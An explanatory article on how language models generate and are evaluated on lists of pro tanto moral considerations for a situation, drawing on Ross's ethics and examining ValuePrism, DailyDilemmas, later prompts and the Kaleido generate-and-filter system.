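# Generating and validating situation-specific moral considerations with language models

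## What the model is asked to list and what makes a list good

A language model can take a short description of an action and list the moral considerations that bear on it, without recommending what to do. The description is called the *situation*, and it may cover a single action, such as "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", or a dilemma with two options. A *moral consideration* is anything that counts for or against an action without settling whether to do it. In the example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in its favour. A model might list both, along with the friend's right to the truth or a duty to be kind.

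*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with this lie. Its dataset, ValuePrism, links 31,000 situations written by people to about 218,000 considerations written by OpenAI's GPT-4, about seven per situation. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write the situations too. It produced 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, and listed the people each option affects and the values behind it. They then asked six models to choose between the options and recorded which values the choices favoured.

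### Considerations and verdicts

Philosophers call a consideration of this kind *pro tanto*, Latin for "to that extent", meaning that it has some weight but other considerations can outweigh it. The idea owes much to W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930), which used the term "prima facie duty". An act is a prima facie duty when it belongs to a morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be a duty outright if it did not also belong to another such kind. In Ross's example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and on the way has a chance to prevent a serious accident. Ross thinks it right to break the promise and prevent the accident. But the promise still counts, so the person who breaks it feels some compunction and should make it up to the friend somehow.

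Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, and he meant a real feature of the situation. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto" for that reason. He compared the idea to gravitation. Each nearby mass tends to move a body in some direction, and the body's actual movement depends on all the forces together. In the same way, a lie tends to be wrong because it is a lie, and may tend to be right because it spares someone pain.

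Kant would reject this picture of lying, since he held that lying is always wrong, even to a would-be murderer who asks where one's friend is. Ross thought the lie permissible in that case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). For a strict Kantian, the entry "honesty: opposes" would settle the question regardless of the rest of the list. A list of considerations is useful only to someone who thinks that more than one of them could affect the answer.

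Even then the list does not produce a verdict. Ross thought the general principles self-evident but regarded any judgement about a particular act as no more than probable opinion. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) write in *Deontological ethics* that he denied there is an algorithm for finding the most pressing duty. A person can only consider the available actions and what favours each. So two people can agree that honesty counts against the lie and that the friend's well-being counts for it, but weigh the two differently and reach opposite conclusions. Sorensen and colleagues likewise start from the observation that people in the same situation may decide differently because they value different things, or value the same things to different extents.

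The weight of a consideration also depends on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the case of killing one innocent person to save others. The victim's right to life presumably outweighs the good of saving two strangers, but the good of saving a billion people presumably outweighs that right. A list for either case would contain much the same entries, a right to life and lives saved, so a reader could not distinguish the two cases from a bare list.

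The idea behind these lists is *value pluralism*, the view that there are several distinct moral values and that they do not reduce to one. Monism holds instead that one ultimate value, such as well-being, underlies the rest. Someone who builds or uses these lists does not have to pick a side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), almost everyone accepts that many different things have value at the level of ordinary choice. A utilitarian can therefore read "honesty" as shorthand for the good effects of telling the truth and still find the entry useful. Sorensen and colleagues take inspiration from pluralism but avoid a hard stance on it.

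Pluralism also differs from relativism, the view that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can say that a proposed consideration is mistaken. Pluralism does, however, explain why reasonable people keep disagreeing. The philosopher John Kekes, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an irresolvable disagreement need not mean the other person is wicked, since it may come from the plurality of values itself.

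### Values, rights, duties and valence

Sorensen and colleagues sort considerations into three kinds. In plain words:

- A *value* is a good or an ideal that people pursue or cherish for its own sake, such as happiness, justice or freedom.
- A *right* is a claim that a person has on others or on society, usually on moral or legal grounds. It may be a claim to receive something, like education, or a claim to be free of something, like enslavement.
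- A *duty* is something a person owes to others or to society. It is a reason to act, or to hold back, whether or not the person wants to, and failing in it may justify blame or guilt.

On this definition a duty can be hard to override, but it is still pro tanto.

The three kinds overlap a good deal. For the situation "robbing for eating", GPT-4 listed both the victim's right to property and a duty to respect others' property. Both count against the robbery, and they describe nearly the same fact from the victim's side and the robber's. Ross had noticed these two sides, and that "claim" is a natural word for what the other person has, while ordinary language has no matching word for the position of the person who must meet the claim. Because of this overlap, a pipeline's list of seven items may contain only five or six separate considerations.

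A related problem is how finely to divide considerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross traced the wrongness of lying to two more basic duties: the duty not to injure people and the duty to keep promises, since entering a conversation implies a promise to speak truthfully. Critics reply that truthfulness belongs on the list of basic duties in its own right. If one model lists "honesty" and another lists "harm to the friend" and "breach of an implicit understanding", it is not obvious that either has missed anything.

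ValuePrism also counts more things as values than many moral philosophers would. For "using your friend's coupon for a purchase", GPT-4 lists "economic pragmatism", meaning that the coupon saves money. Ross came to think that seeking one's own pleasure is neither morally right nor morally wrong, so he might well have rejected this item. Anyone marking it as relevant or irrelevant needs to know whether self-interest counts.

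*Valence* is the direction in which a consideration counts. ValuePrism uses three labels for it: a consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. In the coupon example, GPT-4 labelled honesty "either". Honesty is an objection only if the buyer took the coupon without the friend's permission, and the description doesn't say whether that happened. Valence does not indicate weight, so three supporting considerations against one opposing consideration do not amount to a case for the action.

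Chiu and colleagues handle direction differently, by attaching each value to one of the two options. In one dilemma, friends serve a dinner guest a dish that the guest dislikes. Chiu and colleagues attach care to eating it, because the friends took trouble over the meal, and honesty about one's feelings to leaving it. This dilemma is similar to the lie that protects a friend's feelings, but it presents the two sides as separate choices. They also record whose value each one is. In this example, care is the friends' value and honesty is the guest's.

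### Correct, complete, and by whose lights

How far to trust a list depends on whether each item is relevant to the situation, whether the list includes everything relevant, and whose judgement decides both.

*Correctness* is the share of the listed items that bear on the situation. *Completeness* is the share of the considerations bearing on the situation that the list contains. If $L$ is the set of listed items and $B$ the set of considerations that really bear on the situation, then

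$$\text{correctness} = \frac{|L \cap B|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|L \cap B|}{|B|}.$$

(Computer scientists know these as precision and recall.) A list can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that exactly ten considerations bear on the lie, five on each side, and that a model returns these five:

1. Honesty
2. Trust between friends
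3. The friend's right to truthful information
4. Respect for the friend's autonomy
5. A duty not to deceive

Every item is relevant, so correctness is 100%, while completeness is 50%. The list leaves out the friend's well-being, kindness and everything else that might favour the lie, so a reader who relied on it would think there was no reason to lie. A five-item list with three considerations from one side and two from the other would be much more useful but score the same, because neither percentage depends on which considerations are missing.

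A model can just as easily list too much. If it returned all ten relevant items plus ten like "economic well-being" (Sorensen and colleagues' example of a value irrelevant to this lie), it would score 100% on completeness and 50% on correctness. A designer who rewards only correctness will tend to get short, safe lists, while one who rewards only completeness will get long, padded lists.

Completeness is much harder to measure than correctness. A person can check correctness by reading each item and accepting or rejecting it. Checking completeness requires knowing $B$, and nobody has a full list of everything that bears on a white lie, so the person checking has to think of what is missing.

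Ross proposed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others), and described the list as "correct as far as it goes though not necessarily complete". He seems to have expected critics mostly to add duties and seldom to remove them. Many of the later proposals that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses are additions, such as veracity, or fairness in the distribution of wealth, although some critics want a shorter list. Philosophers are still amending this list of seven broad duties after ninety years, so a claim that a list of considerations is complete should be taken to mean only that the people consulted found no gap.

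Researchers who check a model's lists must choose whom to recruit as *annotators*, the people who judge the output. A different pool of annotators might accept different items and notice different gaps. Ross faced the same choice because he took moral convictions as his evidence, much as a scientist takes observations. He sometimes appealed to the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" and sometimes to those of the "plain man". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these may differ, and that Ross's case against his rivals weakens if they do.

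The wording of the question put to annotators also matters. Sorensen and colleagues observe that people can recognise why a value would matter to others without holding it themselves. An annotator who thinks white lies are harmless can still say that honesty is reasonable to raise, but may not agree with it. A figure for correctness therefore means little unless the reader knows whether annotators were asked if an item was reasonable or if they agreed with it.

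### Why researchers turned to a model

Sorensen and colleagues considered having people write the lists. They found it quite hard to produce a comprehensive set of values, rights and duties for a situation, and much easier to judge an existing one. They also concluded that hiring crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to write lists for a dataset of this size would cost too much.

Generating all of ValuePrism with GPT-4 cost $1,043.80, or a little over three cents per situation. Having three crowdworkers check the output for about a tenth of the situations cost $4,680, or about $1.56 per situation. At that rate, having one crowdworker instead of three check every situation would have cost roughly $16,000, and writing the lists from scratch would surely take longer than checking them.

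Chiu and colleagues had another reason, which was that collecting real dilemmas, for instance from Reddit posts, raises privacy and consent problems that invented dilemmas largely avoid.

Low cost would be a poor reason to use a model if its lists were much worse than people's. Sorensen and colleagues found that they could write more precise lists than GPT-4, while GPT-4 often did better on breadth, though they describe this finding as anecdotal. The advantage in breadth is plausible, since a person tends to stop after the first few considerations that come to mind and a model can easily go on. But they compared GPT-4 with a handful of researchers who had spent months thinking about values. GPT-4's reported advantage, completeness, is also harder to verify than its reported weakness, correctness, which annotators can check item by item.

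## Prompting a model for considerations: ValuePrism and DailyDilemmas

GPT-4 wrote the considerations in both ValuePrism and DailyDilemmas, but the two teams prompted it differently. Sorensen and colleagues gave it short actions that people had typed and asked for all the relevant values, rights and duties at once. Chiu and colleagues had it invent a dilemma and then, in separate steps, imagine what could go wrong, name the people involved, and list what each of them values. Both designs are several years old, but they involve most of the choices a builder still has to make.

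### ValuePrism: one prompt for the whole list

The situations in ValuePrism came from Delphi, an earlier research model that gave moral verdicts on actions visitors typed into its public demo. Between 2021 and 2023, visitors typed about 1.3 million entries, which they had agreed to let researchers record and use. Sorensen and colleagues kept about 31,000 of them.

They removed questions by keyword matching. They then gave Flan-T5, an open language model from Google, a few labelled examples and used it to identify entries that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality. Flan-T5 also labelled toxic and sexually explicit entries, which made up an outsize share of the total. To keep these from dominating, they drew 95% of the final situations from the cleaner entries and only 5% from the rest. This made the situations more varied. The ratio of distinct two-word sequences to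 dataset length rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

For each situation, the team sent GPT-4 the same instructions. These asked for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", even if the values sometimes oppose each other, and defined values, rights and duties in a paragraph each. For every item GPT-4 had to give:

- a short name, such as "Honesty"
- an explanation of one to three sentences connecting the item to the situation
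- a valence (supports, opposes or either)
- for duties only, whether the duty is "perfect" (owed to someone in particular, like not plagiarising a person's work) or "imperfect" (owed to no one in particular, like giving to charity)

The team instructed GPT-4 to write "N/A" under the heading for values, rights or duties if it had nothing relevant to list there. The instructions ended with a template with blanks instead of a worked example, so GPT-4 had no sample content to copy. The fixed layout also let the team extract the items with simple pattern matching.

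The phrase "any and all" favours completeness over correctness, and "that people may hold" sets a low bar for inclusion. For "opening the refrigerator without apologising", GPT-4 listed a duty to respect others' property because the refrigerator might belong to someone else. The "N/A" option counters this tendency by letting the model leave a category empty. For "calling your dad on his birthday", GPT-4 gave three values and two duties and wrote "N/A" under rights. All five considerations favoured the call, even though the instructions mentioned opposing values.

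A harder case is "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital". GPT-4 returned eight items:

| Kind | Item | Explanation, in short | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Speeding endangers the driver, passengers and others | Opposes |
| Value | Well-being | The wife may need urgent care | Supports |
| Value | Respect for the law | Living in a society includes obeying traffic laws | Opposes |
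| Right | Right to access healthcare | The wife has a right to timely treatment | Supports |
| Right | Right to safety | Other road users have a right not to face reckless driving | Opposes |
| Duty | Duty to protect one's family | A spouse must see to a partner's safety and medical care | Supports |
| Duty | Duty to obey the law | Citizens must keep to rules such as the speed limit | Opposes |
| Duty | Duty to drive responsibly | Drivers must respect the safety of others | Opposes |

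All eight items are relevant to the decision, but they cover about three concerns: the danger on the road (three items), the wife's medical need (three) and the law (two). Five items oppose speeding and three support it, though that count mostly reflects how GPT-4 divided up the concerns. Anyone who shows such a list to users should probably merge the duplicates first.

The situation also leaves out the facts that would decide most real cases, such as how ill the wife is and whether an ambulance would be quicker. GPT-4 hedged in its explanation, writing that she "may require" urgent attention, but it labeled well-being "supports" rather than "either". Speeding would do little for her well-being if she had a sprained wrist, and she is one of the passengers described as at risk in the safety item.

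The perfect and imperfect labels were less consistent. GPT-4 called the duty to obey the speed limit perfect, though it is hard to name the particular person a driver owes it to. For "robbing for eating", it called a very similar duty to uphold the law imperfect. Sorensen and colleagues ignored these labels when they built the final dataset. GPT-4 can get any extra label wrong, and somebody has to check it, so it makes sense to ask only for labels that will be used.

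Across the dataset, GPT-4 produced an average of 3.15 values, 1.58 rights and 2.31 duties per situation. The full run took place between May and July 2023 and cost about half a cent per item, including the explanation and valence.

The names repeat often, especially for values. About 97,700 values share 4,200 distinct names, so each name appears about 23 times on average. The 71,600 duties share 12,800 names, which appear fewer than six times each on average. GPT-4 therefore tended to give values general names and to fit duties more closely to the situation. "Safety" appears both in the speeding case and in the list for "giving support to a drug addict", where it refers to the risks of drug addiction. Only the explanations distinguish the two uses, so a pipeline that keeps the names and discards the explanations loses most of what is specific to the situation.

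### DailyDilemmas: from a seed action to the people affected

Chiu and colleagues also began with actions that people had written about, but used them only as seeds. They took the actions from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday social norms drawn from Reddit. Its annotators had estimated what share of people would agree with a judgement about each action. Chiu and colleagues chose actions with estimated agreement of about 50%, or between 75% and 90%, to avoid cases with an obvious answer.

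GPT-4 then worked through five steps:

1. **Write a dilemma in three sentences.** The first gives the background, the second explains why there is a dilemma, and the third asks a question with two possible answers. The question had to start with "Do", "Does", "Should" or "Would", which forces a choice between doing something and not doing it.
2. **Imagine a bad outcome for each option,** in a story of about 80 words. The team chose bad outcomes because of loss aversion, the psychological finding that losses affect people more strongly than equal gains.
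3. **Name the parties in each story,** both those directly affected and those indirectly affected.
4. **List the values of each party** in short, concrete phrases.
5. **Give a one-sentence reason for each value.**

The stories are meant to bring in people the dilemma doesn't mention, and the later steps cover the outcome from each person's position.

In the paper's main example, the seed is "When you don't like a certain food, eating it." GPT-4 turned this into the dilemma of the dinner guest and the disliked dish. In the story for eating it, the guest forces the food down and gets food poisoning, and the friend feels guilty. In the story for refusing, the friend feels hurt and the evening becomes awkward. GPT-4 drew these parties and values from the two stories:

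| Option | Party | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the dish | Guest | Respect for others' effort, self-sacrifice |
| Eat the dish | Friend | Care, effort |
| Eat the dish | Other guests | Observance |
| Eat the dish | Health care provider | Professionalism, responsibility |
| Leave the dish | Guest | Honesty, authenticity |
| Leave the dish | Friend | Effort, vulnerability |
| Leave the dish | Other guests | (none given) |

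Respect for the friend's effort is a good reason to eat the dish, and honesty is a good reason to admit to disliking it. But the health care provider's values, professionalism and responsibility, give the guest no reason to eat the dish or to leave it. The guest dislikes the food, but nothing in the dilemma suggests that it is unsafe. GPT-4 invented the food poisoning in the second step, named a health care provider to treat the patient in the third, and then assigned the provider those two values because health workers have a duty to provide care. It left out the guest's own health, which is the consideration that a risk of food poisoning would raise.

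Other entries look like attempts to fill a slot. The model assigns the other guests "observance" because they would witness the guest's behaviour, but observance in that sense is hardly a moral value. For refusal, it gives them a reason but no value. The instructions for this step, unlike those for ValuePrism, did not offer "N/A" as an answer.

The lists also don't show whether an option serves or harms the values under it. The friend's effort appears under both options, though it surely counts in favour of eating. It is listed under refusal because refusing would slight that effort. When Chiu and colleagues later had models choose between the options, they counted the values under the chosen option as "selected" and those under the other as "neglected". This method would count a model that chose to eat the dish as preferring professionalism. Some of this noise may cancel out when averaged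 over many dilemmas, but that doesn't help a person reading the list for a single dilemma. Asking separately about valence, as ValuePrism does, would help.

#### Removing the rare values

Chiu and colleagues generated more than 50,000 dilemmas this way. They then removed every value that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301. They sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics, such as family, the workplace, and religion and tradition, and sampled 80 from each to get the 1,360 in the dataset.

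The cut-off makes sense for the paper's purpose of measuring which values models favour, because a value that comes up only a few times gives too little data. But it removes the wrong things from a list that is supposed to be complete. A consideration that bears on one dilemma in 600 would appear in about 83 of the 50,000 and be removed from all of them, even if it were the most important consideration in each. People are also most likely to overlook unusual considerations, so a model's help would be most useful for finding them.

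Another problem is that the cut-off applies to names rather than ideas. "Dependence" and "dependency" both survived as separate values, while a fairly common consideration that GPT-4 worded in twenty different ways could fall below 100 under each wording. Grouping similar names before counting would fix this, but the cut-off would still remove considerations that really are rare.

### One pass or party by party

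Neither team tried both methods on the same situations, so there is no direct measurement of which gives more correct or more complete lists. The examples show how each method can fail.

With a single prompt, the model has to include the affected people without a reminder, which GPT-4 often did. For speeding, it listed the rights of other drivers and pedestrians, whom the situation never mentions. For "Gifting a bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf", it listed the possibility that the gift would not be much use to the students. Listing the affected parties first helps when the model would otherwise miss someone. For speeding, this step might have added the hospital staff or the police, but it is unclear whether including them would have produced useful considerations.

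The party-by-party method also depends on every step being sound. If each of the four steps after the dilemma were sound 95% of the time and errors were independent, all four would be sound only about 81% of the time. The food poisoning example shows how one questionable detail can carry through every later step, even when each step is reasonable given the one before it.

The two pipelines also treat missing facts differently. GPT-4's explanations in ValuePrism are often conditional. For example, there may be a duty of care towards a drug addict if the person giving support is a relative or a professional. In DailyDilemmas, GPT-4 filled in the missing facts by making up a story for each option. A story can reveal an overlooked risk, but a single story shows only one of many possible outcomes, and by design a bad one. A developer who keeps the stories could ask for several per option, both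 good and bad. Marking each value that depends on an invented detail would then show readers that the health worker matters only if the guest falls ill.

Having GPT-4 write the dilemma also makes the later steps easier. The question in the dinner example, whether to eat the food "to avoid hurting your friend's feelings" or to "honestly admit" disliking it, already contains two of the main considerations. The person who typed the speeding example into Delphi named no values, and many people who ask for advice don't either. A pipeline that works well on tidy three-sentence dilemmas may therefore do worse on messages from real users.

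### Which situations the lists cover

An average over a dataset also depends on what the situations are about. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped their situations by similarity, the largest group, with 732 situations, was about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The next largest, about giving to charity, had 81. Groups of 60 to 80 situations were about killing or sparing mosquitoes, killing a bear, and the trolley problem (a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several). Many visitors to Delphi were apparently testing it with standard puzzles or odd requests rather than seeking help with a decision.

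The bread situations have little effect on overall averages. They make up 2.4% of the dataset, so even if GPT-4 handled all of them perfectly, this could raise an average score by at most 2.4 percentage points. They matter more when the data is used to train a model. Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido, their smaller model for generating and filtering considerations, on 80% of the situations and set aside 10% for testing. A random split would put around 70 of the bread situations in the test set and nearly 600 very similar ones in the training set.

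The mix of situations also affects which considerations seem related. In ValuePrism, human life often appears alongside utilitarianism, and the well-being of children alongside discipline. Sorensen and colleagues trace the first pairing to trolley problems, including one about sacrificing eighty men to save Bill Clinton, and the second to situations about spanking. These pairings mostly reflect what people typed into Delphi rather than facts about morality.

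DailyDilemmas avoids this kind of concentration by taking 80 dilemmas from each topic. Equal numbers are not representative either, since most people face more dilemmas at work than about wildlife. Sampling topics evenly also doesn't correct for GPT-4's tendencies in choosing values or ensure that its invented dilemmas resemble real ones. The team checked that resemblance separately against Reddit posts.

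*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses real dilemmas instead of invented stories. It draws on 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums, using an existing dataset that gives two options for each post and the benefits and drawbacks of each. However, 54% of the posts come from one forum, r/AskWomenAdvice, so the overall figures mainly reflect the dilemmas people post there.

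A good result on ValuePrism is only weak evidence that a pipeline will work well on medical decisions or disputes between colleagues, so builders should test a pipeline on situations like those it will be used for.

### Free wording, fixed lists and derived precepts

GPT-4's outputs in both datasets show what a model from 2023 or 2024 could do. Chiu and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly because Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, could not reliably follow their instructions about parties and values. They set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, partly because higher settings sometimes broke the format. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so a builder can now choose a format mainly for its usefulness.

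One such choice is whether the model may name considerations in its own words. The prompt in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) restricts the model to a list of 16 values. It presents a dilemma with four options and requires one to three values from the list for each option, with no new names or synonyms. The model must answer in JSON, a machine-readable format, with no explanation.

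A fixed list makes counting simple and gets rid of near-duplicates like "dependence" and "dependency". A person or a program can also easily go through all 16 values and check whether each applies, but this only establishes completeness relative to the list. If the list lacks a suitable value, the model has to leave the consideration out or assign it to a value that fits poorly.

Chen and colleagues instead let GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, name values freely in one to four words, which produced 2,288 different names. They grouped names with similar meanings and had GPT-4o label the groups. Repeating this gave 175 values, then 33 broader ones, and finally four very broad ones. "Perseverance in Love", for example, became part of "Loyalty in Relationship", then of "Commitment", and finally of "Benevolence & Connection".

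For most uses this seems better than a frequency cut-off, because rare values stay in the data as part of a larger group and a reader can still look up the original wording. But the broadest groups are too coarse for a list of considerations. Loyalty to a partner and care for a stranger could easily both fall under "Benevolence & Connection", and seeing that label twice would not help a person choose between them.

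Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, combined a fixed list with wording specific to the situation. They were building a test of language models as moral assistants, meaning systems that help people deliberate without deciding for them. They argue that no precept, such as "do not lie", holds in every situation, while an abstract value such as fairness can require different things in different places. So their method starts from a set of values and derives a precept from each one. For a situation $q$ and a value $v$,

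$$f(q, v) = p,$$

where $p$ is what the value requires in that situation. The function is partial, meaning that it gives no precept where the value has nothing to say about the situation. In a second step, the model judges whether the likely consequences of each possible action satisfy the precept or contradict it.

One of their examples concerns a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model derives the precept of upholding the sanctity of life from the value of sanctity, then judges that helping the patient die contradicts this precept. Splitting the reasoning into two steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. One person might accept that sanctity matters here but think that it requires a dignified death, while another might accept the precept but dispute what follows from it. The label "Sanctity: opposes" alone would hide this difference. A limitation of the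 second step is that it allows only yes or no, with no equivalent of ValuePrism's "either".

The first step appears to be harder for models. Galatolo and colleagues had 18 open models write both kinds of reasoning and used a trained classifier to grade them. For 17 of the 18, the classifier accepted more of the second-step reasoning than of the first. The best model on the first step, a mid-sized version of Google's Gemma 3, scored 80% on that step and 98% on the second. These scores are rough, since the classifier matched human labels on only 75% of its test examples.

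In the same work, for each combination of a precept and an action, Galatolo and colleagues had OpenAI models write one argument that the action satisfies the precept and another that it contradicts it. They wanted wrong arguments that sound plausible. If a model can argue convincingly for either label, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the label is right.

Their choice of values also illustrates the main weakness of fixed lists. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory whose five foundations are usually given as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, and sanctity or purity. Because honesty is not on the list, the most obvious objection to a lie that protects a friend's feelings would have to be expressed indirectly, perhaps as a matter of fairness or loyalty. Galatolo and colleagues say that a moral assistant should be able to work with other sets of values, as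 it would need to in this situation.

### How many items, and how much each one weighs

ValuePrism's instructions set no limit on the number of items, but several newer prompts do. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the "single most dominant core value" behind each option. The model had to write two to four sentences of reasoning before naming the value, and could answer "None" if no value was clear. For a person choosing between moving to a city and staying in a small town, it named fulfilment for moving and stability for staying.

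Assigning one value to each option shows clearly what is in conflict, which is what the researchers wanted to study, but it gives a very incomplete list of considerations. If ten considerations bear on the white lie, as before, with five on each side, one value per option can cover at most two of them, or 20%. The limit of three per option in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* raises the maximum to 60%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single option may involve several values and describe their approach as a simplification.

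A low limit reduces padding. The 2026 prompt with 16 values also includes an instruction not to fill all three places if fewer values apply, and to include only values that an option clearly represents. That instruction would probably have removed "observance" from the dinner example. It can also be used without a length limit, which seems better for someone who wants a complete list.

Shorter lists are also easier to rank. ValuePrism doesn't indicate which items matter most, so "respect for the law" looks as important as the wife's need for treatment. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* asks the model to list the most important value first. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives the model a short story and asks it to list up to five features of the situation that a character should consider. The model must explain why these features are important and divide 100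 points among them.

These weights are shares of a total, so a feature with 60 points might be a matter of life and death or merely the least trivial of several trivial things. Adding a new feature also takes points from the others, even though their real importance hasn't changed. The prompt doesn't require the model to say whether each feature counts for or against an action, so anyone building a usable list would have to add this valence. The model must also recommend an action in the same answer, so it may give more points to features that favour the action it is about to recommend.

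The most useful addition in *Discerning What Matters* may be its last question, about what other information would be relevant to deciding how to act. None of the other prompts includes this question. For the speeding case, a good answer would include how urgent the wife's condition is, how busy the roads are and how long an ambulance would take. With that information, a reader could tell whether "well-being: supports" applies or whether getting to the hospital at the speed limit would do just as well.

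## Generating too many considerations and filtering them: Kaleido

A prompt that asks for a finished list makes the model think of considerations and decide which to keep at the same time. Kaleido, the smaller model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on ValuePrism, separates these steps. It generates 100 candidates, and a filter then removes most of them.

Sorensen and colleagues built Kaleido from Flan-T5, the open model they had already used to clean their situations. They trained five versions, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The default version has 3 billion and took 19 hours to train on two graphics processors. They trained each version on data from GPT-4 to do four tasks: naming a consideration for a situation, judging whether a given consideration is relevant, giving its valence and explaining it.

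### The algorithm

To make a list for a new situation, the system goes through these steps:

1. **Generate.** The model writes the 100 considerations it finds most probable for the situation.
2. **Score.** The model judges whether each candidate is relevant. The probability it assigns to "relevant" rather than "irrelevant" is the candidate's relevance score, from 0 to 1.
3. **Sort.** The candidates go in order from the highest score to the lowest.
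4. **Apply the threshold.** Starting at the top, the system drops a candidate if its score is below the threshold for its type. Values, rights and duties each have their own.
5. **Check for duplicates.** The system compares the candidate with the items of the same type already on the list. It drops the candidate if the two share too many words, or if their sentence embeddings (strings of numbers that represent meaning) are too similar.
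6. **Keep** whatever passes both checks, and move on to the next candidate.

In symbols, let $L_k$ be the items of type $k$ already on the list. A candidate $v$ of that type with relevance score $r(v)$ joins them if

$$r(v) \ge T_k, \qquad \max_{u \in L_k} \text{overlap}(v,u) < N, \qquad \max_{u \in L_k} \cos(v,u) < S_k,$$

where $T_k$ is the relevance threshold, $N$ the limit on shared words and $S_k$ the limit on similarity of meaning.

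Here is a made-up run for the lie that protects a friend's feelings, with six candidates instead of 100 and assumed relevance thresholds of 0.60 for values and duties and 0.50 for rights.

| Candidate | Type | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Value | 0.97 | Keep |
| Duty to be honest | Duty | 0.94 | Keep: no other duty on the list yet |
| Friend's well-being | Value | 0.90 | Keep |
| Truthfulness | Value | 0.85 | Drop: too close in meaning to "Honesty" |
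| Right to truthful information | Right | 0.52 | Keep: above the threshold for rights |
| Economic well-being | Value | 0.06 | Drop: below the threshold for values |

"Truthfulness" and "Honesty" share no words, so only the comparison of meanings identifies them as duplicates. Sorting first keeps the higher-scoring version of a duplicate.

Three of the four surviving items are about honesty, because the system never compares a value with a duty or a right. Kaleido's real output for "Stealing candy from a baby" also includes a value, a right and a duty that are all about respect for the baby's property.

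Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found this repetition throughout ValuePrism itself, where only 48.0% of the lists were free of duplicates. Their filter ignores type and compares the explanations. An embedding model flags any pair with a similarity above 0.65, and a larger language model then judges three times whether the two express the same idea. If at least two of the judgments are yes, the filter removes one of the pair. The larger model's judgments matched human labels on about 90% of 100 test pairs. After the team filtered the lists and added to those that had become too short, 90.8% were free of duplicates. The team counted duplicates with the same kind of filter, so the true figure may be lower, but comparing across types still seems clearly better for a list that people will read.

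Sorensen and colleagues chose Kaleido's default thresholds to reproduce GPT-4's choices. They searched for the settings that produced lists closest in wording to GPT-4's on held-out situations. A builder can lower the thresholds to get longer lists or raise them to get shorter ones, which is hard to do as precisely with a prompt.

### What the relevance score learned

Kaleido was trained to judge relevance on examples that no person had labelled. Considerations that GPT-4 had written for a situation counted as relevant, and those drawn from other situations counted as irrelevant. For example, "punctuality" was used as an irrelevant value for cooking a dinner that nobody else likes. On held-out pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer 88.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

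The score therefore measures roughly whether GPT-4 would have produced the item. *Model Card for Kaleido*, from AI2, the research institute that released the model, describes the score this way and warns against reading it as a measure of importance. Scores from the five model sizes correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who marked an item as relevant.

The training data gives reason to expect a gap. If GPT-4 omitted a good consideration and the random draw happened to include it, the model was trained to label it irrelevant. GPT-4's far-fetched considerations, such as the duty to respect others' property when opening a refrigerator, were labeled relevant. Because the irrelevant examples came from other situations, most were off topic. The model therefore had little training in distinguishing sound considerations from strained ones on the same subject, which is the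 harder part of a human annotator's job.

The score changes with the details of a situation. Sorensen and colleagues compared "Leticia kisses Marco" with versions in which Marco doesn't agree or is sick. Health became relevant only when Marco was sick, and the label for consent changed from "either" to "opposes" when he didn't agree.

They also used the score in a way that fits poorly with the model card's warning. To get a verdict on an action $a$, they added up the valences of all the listed considerations, each multiplied by its relevance:

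$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a).$$

This method uses each consideration's relevance as its weight. But GPT-4 might be almost certain to mention something that matters very little, and property would be counted three times in the candy example because three items concern it. Across four sets of moral judgements, these verdicts were more accurate than always giving the most common answer, by margins that ranged from small (48.2% against 46.7%) to large (77.9% against 51.6%).

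### The comparison with GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether people preferred Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's on 200 situations, with two crowdworkers judging each pair of lists. The crowdworkers saw only the names of the considerations, without explanations or valences. They answered three questions:

- **Accuracy:** which list is more correct on average, meaning that it has fewer mistakes or a higher fraction of relevant items?
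- **Coverage:** which list is more complete, ignoring correctness?
- **Overall:** which list do you prefer, following your intuition?

They could call a tie, but the instructions discouraged it. In the table, 50% means level with GPT-4.

| System | Items per list | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido 11B | 8.3 | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Kaleido 3B (default) | 8.2 | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
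| Kaleido 770M | 8.2 | 57.9% | 67.3% | 60.8% |
| Kaleido 220M | 8.1 | 44.9% | 59.0% | 50.8% |
| Kaleido 60M | 8.5 | 32.0% | 53.0% | 37.1% |
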